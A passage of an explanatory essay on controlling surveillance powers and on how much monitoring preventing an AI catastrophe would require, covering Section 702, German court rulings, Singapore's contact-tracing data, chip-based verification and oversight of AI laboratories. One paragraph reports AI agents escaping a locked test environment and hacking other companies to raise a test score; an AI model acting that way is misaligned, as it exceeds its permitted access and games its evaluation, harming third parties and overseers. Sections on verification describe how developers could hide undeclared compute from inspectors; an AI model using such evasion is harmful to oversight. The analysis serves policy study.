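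Larger reforms followed in 2021 and 2022. Agents had to opt in before a search would cover this database, and needed approval for sensitive searches. In 2024 Congress wrote many of the FBI's new rules into law and added others. A supervisor or lawyer now has to approve every search for an American, and the Justice Department has to audit each search within 180 days. With narrow exceptions, agents may no longer run a search solely to find evidence of a crime. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 vote.

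The official counts fell enormously. The figure for 2021 comes from the Dayton Daily News, and *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives the rest:

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

About 1.9 million of the searches in 2021 came from one investigation, in which analysts looked for possible victims of hackers attacking critical infrastructure. The rest still numbered over a million. The figures count distinct search terms, so someone with one phone number and three email addresses might be counted four times.

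Most of the fall came before the 2024 law, after the surveillance court had objected repeatedly and the FBI had changed its systems. The FBI also seems to search more carefully now. The Inspector General concluded that widespread improper searching had apparently stopped, and that most remaining violations were clerical errors such as typing mistakes. The government reports that 98.9 per cent of the searches it reviewed followed the rules, which would leave about 80 violations in 2025.

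This is the best evidence in the American record that control can work. But the Inspector General had only a year of searches to examine after the 2024 law took effect, and declined to say that the problem was over. Several FBI and Justice Department officials also told the Inspector General that the reforms might be leading agents to avoid searches they ought to run, and that agents could miss a serious threat as a result.

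### Searches that nobody counted

The counts also depend on the FBI recording its searches. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of a tool that let agents pick a target's phone number or email address, see a list of people who had been in contact with it, and filter the messages by person. Choosing an American from the list had the same effect as searching for that American. But the FBI did not count it as a search, so nobody recorded a reason for it or audited it. The department reported that it had switched the tool off in early 2025.

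The Brennan Center says the FBI went on using a similar tool, and that the NSA and CIA used such tools too, relying on newspaper accounts of a March 2026 court opinion that is still classified. If so, the figures for 2024 and 2025 are too low by an unknown amount. In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026), Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, replied that most of the uncounted searches would probably have been lawful, since agents were filtering material they were already allowed to see, but he admitted that nobody had the data to confirm this. According to the same article, the court held that such filtering counts as a search when agents use it to look for Americans, and the government planned to appeal.

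Gerstell may well be right about most of the searches. But the audit, the most demanding safeguard in the 2024 law, could cover only what the FBI had decided to call a search, so someone outside the FBI had to notice the tool before its use could be audited.

Some oversight bodies have become weaker. Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats, to check that counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one member, too few for the board to act formally. A district judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in May, but an appeals court let them stand while the government appealed. The board's staff kept working and later produced a report on Section 702, but a staff report does not carry the authority of a report from a bipartisan board.

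The FBI's own audit office also lost status. Attorney General William Barr had ordered its creation in 2020, after the early violations. It was always short of staff, and in March 2025 its employees learned that it would become part of another division and lose its assistant director. At the time, the reported numbers were at their best, and few people would have seen an urgent need to protect the auditors.

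### Congress lets the law lapse

Congress has never made Section 702 permanent, so the law expires every few years unless it is renewed. This forces a debate even when nothing has leaked. In 2026 the debate ended without a renewal, and the law expired.

Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes how the law expired on 12 June. Privacy-minded Republicans wanted a warrant requirement and blocked attempts to renew the law unchanged. After several short extensions, the House passed a three-year renewal in April, but it stalled in the Senate. Democratic support then collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist from housing finance, to temporarily run the office of the director of national intelligence. A further short extension failed in the House on 11 June, when 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voted against it.

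The surveillance didn't stop, because the court had approved another year of collection in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the 2008 law keeps such approvals in force until they run out, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Anticipating this gap, two senior Republican senators had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill it.

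With no visible consequences, the urgency faded on both sides. Supporters had warned that American intelligence would go blind, but this did not happen, and the programme continued even though opponents had stopped the law. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that in November the top Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, thought the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. The plan was to attach the renewal to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and more than 25 civil society groups had written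 to oppose the plan.

The expiry date gave critics leverage, and Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. But it is a blunt check, because members of Congress voted partly based on who ran the intelligence agencies. Trump also later said he would not approve a renewal unless an unrelated election bill came with it.

The courts have not settled the warrant question either. In February 2025, in the Hasbajrami case, a federal district court in New York became the first to find that the government needed a warrant for such searches. By March 2026 the case was before the appeals court for the second time (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

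Meanwhile, the number of foreign targets in the programme rose by 30 per cent, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. The 2024 law that tightened the rules for searches also widened the range of businesses that the government can compel to help, as Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center pointed out in testimony. American society has pushed hardest to restrain the part of the system that affects Americans, and even a warrant requirement would not protect the foreigners whose messages the agencies collect.

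### Germany protects foreigners too

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further. Snowden's leaks led to a parliamentary inquiry that uncovered how widely Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, was monitoring foreigners abroad. In 2016 parliament responded much as Congress had in 2008, with a law that authorized the practice. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged the law. In May 2020 the court ruled that the German constitution protects the privacy of foreigners' communications even outside Germany, and that the law was unconstitutional.

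The judges gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace the law. They allowed the BND to keep monitoring foreign communications in bulk, but only for defined purposes, with special protection for journalists and lawyers, and under the supervision of an independent body with the powers of a court. Parliament created a control council, which began work in January 2022 and includes former senior judges who review the BND's measures in advance.

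In 2023 the court ruled on police software that combines separate databases to find suspects and connections. It found that the laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed this too freely because they did not require a serious enough danger first. The American case over the NSA's wiretaps had failed because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had listened to them. The German court reviewed Hamburg's law even though police there had not yet used the power, which is the kind of protection that Pettit's theory of freedom calls for.

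This is a stronger check than any the United States has, but it has limits. Seven years passed between Snowden's leaks and the 2020 ruling, and the BND kept working throughout. In 2024 the court found fault with another of the BND's surveillance powers and with the independent oversight of it, and again let the agency continue while parliament rewrote the law. Many Germans also remember the Stasi, which gives them a reason for caution that other countries lack. A country that copied the court's rulings would not necessarily have the public support that makes politicians obey them.

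### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Emergency systems have the same problem over a shorter period. Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to trace people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones, and later small tokens, used Bluetooth to record which other devices had been nearby. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing. By the end of the year about 78 per cent of residents had joined, partly because they expected to need it to enter shops and workplaces.

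On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. A minister replied that they could, because Singapore's criminal procedure code let them demand any data for an investigation. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, said he had not thought of the code when he made the original promise. The police had already used the power in a murder case.

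Nobody seems to have planned this. The general law was older than the app and automatically overrode the promise. A system built to prevent an AI catastrophe could have the same problem, since it would collect far more than Bluetooth contacts and every country has general laws that let the police demand evidence.

Within a month, Parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. This was much better than leaving the power unlimited, but it did not restore the original promise. The government shut TraceTogether down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder case. The system therefore ended when the emergency did, unlike most of the powers that Congress created after 2001.

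### A supplier tries to set limits

The American government has usually found companies willing to help it watch people, such as the telegraph companies. Yahoo refused an order under the law that preceded Section 702, and in 2008 the surveillance court forced it to comply. In 2026 an AI company tried to set limits in advance.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued.

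The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

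The government's argument has some force. No military would want a supplier that could change how a system behaves during an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the Pentagon may do. If Anthropic could forbid mass surveillance, another company with different values could forbid something that voters had chosen.

But the company was asking for a limit on surveillance at a time when the law allowed a good deal of it. Agencies can buy Americans' personal information from data brokers without a warrant, and the groups that wrote to Congress in November asked it to close this loophole. AI makes such data much more useful because it can combine millions of scattered records that no team of analysts would have time to read. A supplier can also refuse before any abuse happens, whereas the Church Committee came after decades of abuse and Snowden's disclosures came after years of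 it.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect the public only weakly, because the Pentagon could buy from a less demanding company unless a law bound all suppliers. The case matters more for the effect it may have on other companies. If the designation survives, those that depend on government contracts will have a strong reason not to ask what their products are used for.

### How long correction took

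The cases can be compared by when each practice began, when the public or the courts learned of it, and when the rules changed.

| Practice | Began | Came to light | Rules changed | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying telegrams, spying on domestic groups | 1940s to 1960s | 1974–75 | 1978 | Journalists, then a Senate committee |
| Wiretaps without warrants | 2001 | 2005 | 2008, mostly to allow them | Journalists |
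| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2006 in part, 2013 in full | 2015 | Journalists, then Snowden |
| Improper FBI searches | About 2016 | 2018 | 2019–24 | Justice Department reviewers and the surveillance court |
| German monitoring of foreigners | Before 2013 | 2014 | 2016 to allow it, 2022 to limit it | A parliamentary inquiry |
| Police use of TraceTogether | 2020 | January 2021 | February 2021 | A member of parliament |

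Legislators can change the law to allow a surveillance practice much faster than they can end it. In the American cases, correction took between about seven years and more than thirty. Singapore took less than a year, but its new law, like the American law of 2008 and the German one of 2016, mainly authorized what officials were already doing.

Viola and Laidler observe that societies usually learn about surveillance programmes from whistleblowers or the press. Inside the government, Justice Department reviewers and surveillance court judges found the FBI's violations. All of these people needed access to secrets, and some broke the law to reveal what they knew. A monitoring system with a small staff and mostly automatic decisions would have fewer potential whistleblowers, although its logs might give auditors more evidence.

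Society also did not always want the state to stop. For several years after 2001, between 55 and 60 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the government's approach to civil liberties was about right. In 1987 the economist Robert Higgs had described this pattern as a ratchet, in which government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never back to its former size. In the United States the Red Queen race, in which state and society grow together, has mostly taken this form. Society gained a surveillance court, published statistics, audits and expiry dates, while the state gained the ability and legal authority to collect the messages of 350,000 targets at a time.

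Control of surveillance powers has been a partial success. The law is much stricter than it was in 1970, and the FBI almost certainly searches for Americans less often than it did in 2021. The balance of power is harder to judge, because the controls on searches rely on records that the FBI keeps about itself, and a president can empty the oversight board meant to check them. Acemoglu and Robinson were right that secrecy let the agencies grow unchecked. But the agencies kept most of their powers after the secrecy ended, so secrecy cannot have been the whole problem.

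The record is also too short to show that the risk of lasting despotism is low enough. In the earlier calculation, the illustrative system was worth building only if it added less than about 1 chance in 1,200 of lasting despotism each year. The United States has had large intelligence agencies for about eighty years without becoming a despotism, but it would have had a 5 per cent chance of avoiding despotism for that long even if the annual risk had been 1 in 27. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,200 with the same confidence would take about 3,600 years without a failure, added up across every country with such a system, and no democracy has yet spent one year under the kind of monitoring Bostrom describes.

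## How much monitoring would preventing an AI catastrophe require?

Broad monitoring carries a risk of lasting despotism that nobody can rule out, so it is worth adopting only if narrower monitoring would fail. For AI, that depends on how the catastrophe came about, because many of the possible causes lie inside a small number of companies.

### Which AI dangers call for watching everyone?

Bostrom classes the race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, as a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have strong incentives to do something that could devastate civilization. As a comparison, he imagines that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but they might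 have tested the bomb anyway because Hitler might not have waited. An AI company that has doubts about its new model but expects a rival to go ahead regardless is in a similar position.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. Letting them see one another's work would therefore not be enough. They would also need an agreement with penalties for breaking it, and enforcing it would require monitoring AI developers and any governments behind them to detect breaches.

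Developers can lose control of AI with or without a race. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios, the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

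If a company caused a disaster like this by cutting corners to keep up with rivals, Bostrom would class it as Type 2a. If the company would have gone ahead even without rivals, because it wrongly believed the system was safe, the disaster would be Type 0, his category for bad luck. Either way, preventing it would mean monitoring the laboratory. An escaped system that had copied itself widely would be harder to contain, but investigators would be searching computers and networks for software, so a camera around everyone's neck would help them very little.

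Individuals who use AI to cause mass harm are a Type-1 danger, and almost anyone could be such a person. Bostrom's case for ubiquitous monitoring rests mainly on this type. He makes a partial exception for some Type-2b dangers, in which a great many people each do a little damage. For example, states might need far more surveillance to control criminal gangs if a new technology let them grow without limit. AI could conceivably have that effect, but this is more speculative than someone using it to design a pathogen.

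Even a Type-1 danger does not always require monitoring everyone. Bostrom points out that a new weapon might at first need specialized equipment, so for several years only people in a certain kind of laboratory could make it. With AI, how much monitoring is possible depends largely on where the model runs. A company that runs a chatbot can monitor what its users ask, but it cannot monitor someone who has downloaded a model and uses it at home.

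### Five levels of monitoring

Possible measures range from watching a few thousand buildings to watching billions of people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, meaning companies that build the most capable models. The other figures below are rough orders of magnitude.

| What to monitor | Who is watched | Roughly how many | What it could catch | What it would miss |
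|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Operators of sites with thousands of AI chips | Hundreds to a few thousand sites | Large secret projects | What an approved site is doing |
| Large training runs | Developers of the most capable models | Five, or perhaps twenty with those close behind | Forbidden or untested models | Smaller runs, and misuse of approved models |
| Work inside laboratories | Staff and the AI agents they run | Thousands to tens of thousands of people | Skipped tests, hidden incidents, systems that escape | Anything outside the laboratory |
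| User accounts | Customers of AI companies | Hundreds of millions or more | Attempts to misuse a company's own model | People who run a model themselves |
| Privately run models | Anyone with a suitable computer | Potentially billions | Misuse of downloaded models | People who need no AI to do harm |

Extending monitoring from laboratory staff to user accounts multiplies the number of people watched by at least 10,000 and brings in ordinary people who have no role in building AI.

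### Counting chips

Chips are convenient to monitor because the largest AI projects need so many of them, and the best AI chips have few other uses. Electricity and mathematical ideas are just as necessary but have many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, defines large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. At the low end, 2,000 chips for two months is 4,000 chip-months. Someone with a single chip would need more than 300 years to do the same computing, so inspectors could safely ignore home computers.

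*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends the same approach in two steps. Inspectors would first rule out all the computers that could not support a large training run, then check that the remaining data centres were not being used for one. The size of a training run is a proxy for its danger. Banning dangerous models directly would be better, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to identify them in advance.

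A limit on size would lose its value if training came to need fewer chips. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 20,000 chips for three months, or 60,000 chip-months, and better methods and chips cut this to a third every year. After about two and a half years, the same model would take fewer than 4,000 chip-months. Inspectors would then have to lower the threshold and look at smaller chip owners, or accept that they would miss the model. Baker and colleagues think a much lower threshold might be impractically intrusive, because it would cover consumer hardware.

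### How could inspectors verify a training run?

Suppose a company has trained a model and has told inspectors which data, code and chips it used. Baker and colleagues break the inspectors' task into four parts:

- **Check that the company trained the model as it said.** The company saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspectors choose some stretches at random, repeat them on a computer they trust, and see whether they get the same result.
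- **Check that the model meets the rules.** The inspectors run agreed tests on it, for example on how much it would help someone build a weapon.
- **Account for the rest of the data centre.** All the declared work has to add up to what the chips could have done in that time.
- **Look for hidden data centres.** Intelligence agencies, satellite images and whistleblowers are the main sources.

Random checks are much more likely to catch large lies than small ones. Suppose a company divides a training run into 1,000 stretches and misreports 20 of them. Inspectors who repeated 100 stretches chosen at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If the company misreported only one stretch, the chance would be 10 per cent.

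The accounting has a similar weakness. Inspectors might use power meters to estimate how hard the chips worked. If the estimate could be off by 5 per cent, a site with 20,000 chips could hide 3,000 chip-months of undeclared work over three months, which is less than the 4,000 that counts as large. A site with 100,000 chips could hide 15,000. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent methods, since a cheat would choose whichever part of the system was least likely to expose the violation. If three of the four checks each had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation and the other had 30 per cent, a cheat who chose the weakest would face only a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

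A July 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues describes six monitoring methods. Three rely on equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with a few loyal accomplices. Much of the equipment did not exist when the paper was written, and cheats could probably get around it until researchers had made much more progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, which is encouraging, but these answers are outlines, not devices that have survived an attack by a hostile intelligence service.

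Verification equipment that can block forbidden computing could also be abused, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Their methods mostly ignore small-scale computing, which they count as a possible advantage because it limits how far governments can reach. But this means the methods would catch a dangerous training run and miss someone using a finished model to plan an attack. They admit it isn't clear that a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

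### Who would watch the laboratories?

Most current proposals concern the developers. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, in case the world needed them later, but did not ask for a pause. They explained that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

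The government responded mildly, with an accord on superintelligence that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

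Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law instead. His outline, published on 30 November, has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on how fast the most capable models advance. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains what the law would involve. Companies would have to assess a model when they began training it or using it internally, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before anyone sells it. The evaluators would have the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors keep examiners on site. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train a model.

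Evaluators like these would have been well placed to notice something like OpenAI's escaped agents, whereas chip inspectors would have seen only an approved data centre at work. They would also cost little, since even fifty evaluators at each of five companies would be only 250 people. They would have power only over the companies and people who had chosen to work there.

The speed limit targets AI that builds better AI with little human guidance. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Parekh notes in his earlier article, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei told readers this was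 a lot of time in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The proposal suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Parekh points out that it gives the government no role and proposes no enforcement. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is too harsh, because a limit that rises as safeguards improve is still a limit. But if the companies judge their own safeguards while racing each other, the limit will probably rise whenever a rival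 gets close.

The power to block a release matters even more than access. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a proposed federal framework that would have a government agency test every frontier model before release. The agency could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Such testing would be effective only if the agency had enough staff to keep up with every new model. Anthropic had asked for independent evaluators and regular risk reports in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that companies would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days, and that a system for assigning evaluators would stop them from hiring the most lenient one.

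Not everyone welcomes a regulator of this kind. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post at the conservative magazine National Review, reports a cool reception for Amodei's proposals outside his company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful engineering can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a catastrophe could happen even if evaluators confirmed that every company had followed good practice, and monitoring more people would not prevent it.

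None of these measures works for long if only one country adopts them. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a much smaller step than letting inspectors into each other's data centres. An agreement to allow inspections would need the verification methods that Baker and colleagues consider unfinished.

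### What companies already see

AI companies can already watch far more people than any of these inspectors would. They commonly use software to scan conversations for signs of misuse, and they suspend accounts that break their rules. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, human reviewers look at the conversation and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities, but the hackers had already broken into a few of the organizations.

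This kind of monitoring needs few people. Suppose software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of a billion users each month. About 100 full-time reviewers could handle the false alarms at ten minutes each. The earlier Panopticon example assumed the same error rate each day. The reviewers would still have to decide which questions about viruses came from biology students, and a mistake could send the police to an innocent person's home.

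Monitoring for AI catastrophe first resembles mass surveillance when it reaches user accounts. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, so the records may reveal more than the phone records the NSA collected. They would still contain less than the records from Bostrom's freedom tag, which would record everything, because people choose what to tell a chatbot. But police with a legal right to demand evidence could use the company's records for other purposes, as the police in Singapore did with contact-tracing data. Anyone who dislikes this can stop using the service, though that will become harder if people need AI for work and school.

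### Models that anyone can download

Monitoring accounts works only while people depend on a company to run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. No company sees what these users ask, and the users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publishing a model is also irreversible, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn.

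Estimates differ on how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's best was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete, and cites an estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the frontier level of six to seven months earlier.

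The gap may also be closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Trends this fast rarely last, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long advocated open software. But even if the gap stays at four months, an unguarded model will probably be able to do by next summer whatever a well-guarded one can do this winter.

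Slowing the leaders could make this worse. If Anthropic's six-week delay applied to every leading company and the open-weight developers kept their pace, a gap of 93 days would shrink to 51. A delay of 90 days would almost eliminate it. However, the followers may depend partly on the leaders, because some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If the method is important, slowing the leaders would slow the followers too, but nobody outside these companies knows how important it is.

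Governments could instead try to stop developers from publishing dangerous weights. They would then have to watch a few dozen publishers rather than billions of users, so this is a much better option if it works. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models this summer and decided against it. Anthropic says it has never advocated one. A general ban would harm useful projects. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, for which there is almost no commercial market, and a program that lets East African farmers diagnose cassava disease by phone without a signal. A ban limited to models that failed a test for helping with weapons would spare these uses. But Z.ai, which makes the model that led Barry's comparison, and the company behind Kimi are both Chinese, so an American ban would accomplish little without China's agreement.

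### Does each gap lead to wider monitoring?

A government could end up monitoring everyone through a series of sensible steps. Inspectors might first register the largest data centres, then smaller ones as training gets cheaper. If the police asked AI companies to report suspicious users, those users could switch to downloaded models. If companies that rent out computers then had to check what their customers run, the remaining users could buy their own machines. The only step left would be to monitor private computers, which Bostrom's freedom tag would do well because it can read the screen.

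A government need not adopt every level of monitoring. Each new level costs more, intrudes on more people and addresses a smaller share of the danger. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could be designed to keep a model's weights encrypted, so that the model could run only on approved machines. This could make wider monitoring unnecessary for unpublished models, but not for those already in circulation. Someone with a downloaded model would still need materials and skill to build a biological weapon, and governments can monitor the suppliers of those materials.

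Hackers need only a computer, so the argument for monitoring private machines is strongest for cyberattacks. But a cyberattack would have to do extraordinary damage to reach Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. An attack that severe may be possible, for example through power grids, but it is a much narrower danger than cybercrime in general.

These distinctions change the result of the earlier inequality. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10 per cent, with 5 points from races, 3 from accidents and 2 from individuals. Watching everyone would address only the last 2 points, and if narrower measures removed half of those, 1 point would remain. If, as before, the monitoring system removes 80 per cent of the risk and despotism is half as bad as devastation, the system would be worth building only if it added less than 1.6 percentage points to the chance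 of lasting despotism. A government that put the whole 10 per cent into the calculation would accept up to 16 points, ten times the correct limit.

These figures are invented, and someone who thinks open-weight models make individuals the main danger could reasonably assign individuals 6 of the 10 points. The limit would then be 4.8 points. That would strengthen the case for watching everyone, but the case would still depend on the narrower measures removing only half of the danger.

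## Could protection come without watching everyone?

The last calculation assumed that narrower measures would remove half of the danger from individuals. Bostrom's critics have argued that such measures could remove much more, and that individuals are less dangerous than he fears. If either is true, universal monitoring would add little protection.

### Is destruction getting easier?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's article, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see anyone support with data the common belief that guns, germs, aircraft and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had plotted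 a measure of how lethal weapons are. Lethality rose sharply until the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large teams.

This is a reasonable case against a steady trend, but the hypothesis could be true without one, because a single discovery would be enough. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that about $50,000 of electricity contains as much energy as a one-kilotonne explosion, and that a modern American thermonuclear bomb costs only about $8,000 per kilotonne. Most people can't get such bombs because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to obtain. Before physicists understood chain reactions, no data on explosives could have shown that two pieces of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city.

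The long record of harmless inventions is not much comfort either. The world has at least 100 million patents, and one database lists 120 million scientific papers. If each had the same small chance of being a black ball and none was, that chance is probably below 1 in 73 million. If people add eight million patents and papers a year, that limit still allows a risk of about 10 per cent a year, though the true risk may be zero.

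Hanson also warned against relying too much on governance. Legal experts advise against changing the law to fit extreme cases, and he thinks policy for the future may go wrong in the same way. For every unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, someone can describe another that it would cause, and the two are very hard to weigh. The earlier inequality compares them, but it is useful only to someone who has some idea how likely each is. This is a good reason to begin with measures that would be useful whichever danger turns out to be real.

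### Would faster invention be safer?

A more ambitious objection is that people should draw from the urn faster, even if it may contain black balls. Better vaccines or masks could make a deadly pathogen much less harmful. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, the danger depends on how long the antidote takes to follow, and faster research shortens that time. Suppose a weapon is 10 years away and its antidote is 20. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive after 5 and 10 years, so the world would be defenceless for 5 years instead of 10.

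But an antidote doesn't protect people until they have it. One person can release a virus once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions. If deploying the antidote took eight years however fast research went, the gap would shrink only from 18 years to 13. Some weapons may have no antidote.

Bostrom demands a world surveillance state only for a pathogen so deadly that one release could kill billions, and even then he would accept any other safeguard that worked almost perfectly. Critics sometimes wrongly claim that he demands it even if his hypothesis has only a small chance of being true. If ordinary vaccines or masks would stop the pathogen, it isn't a black ball by his definition, so someone who trusts in vaccines is disputing whether such a pathogen is possible.

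The same critics make a stronger argument when they say that a government able to prevent catastrophes may use its power for something else. Many governments pay farm subsidies that waste money and damage the environment, because farmers organize to defend them and most taxpayers hardly notice. A world government could have the same fault. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to keep its position, though these are among the dangers it would exist to prevent.

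### Steering invention at its source

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, asks in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* why society should wait for dangerous inventions to appear and then police their use. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random. He proposes a map of possible technologies that shows which inventions depend on which, like the "tech tree" in strategy games. Researchers could build it from expert surveys, patent records and computer simulations, then mark the branches that seem to lead to black balls. Governments could discourage research on those branches.

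He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who doesn't know every part of a car but knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. But mechanics learn from cars that have broken down, and nobody has watched a technological civilization destroy itself.

A good map might also help the wrong people. Nielsen describes how the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told an author that a crude bomb could be very simple, but deliberately withheld details. A physicist who read the author's book then worked out a design. Nielsen also thinks that early warnings about AI inspired some founders of the leading AI companies. The people most likely to obey a ban are often the least dangerous. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted it for power stations would comply, but North Korea would not.

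Maps of narrower fields could still help funders decide what to support. Bostrom allows for this when he suggests that, for some technologies, there are clues to how dangerous they are before they are invented.

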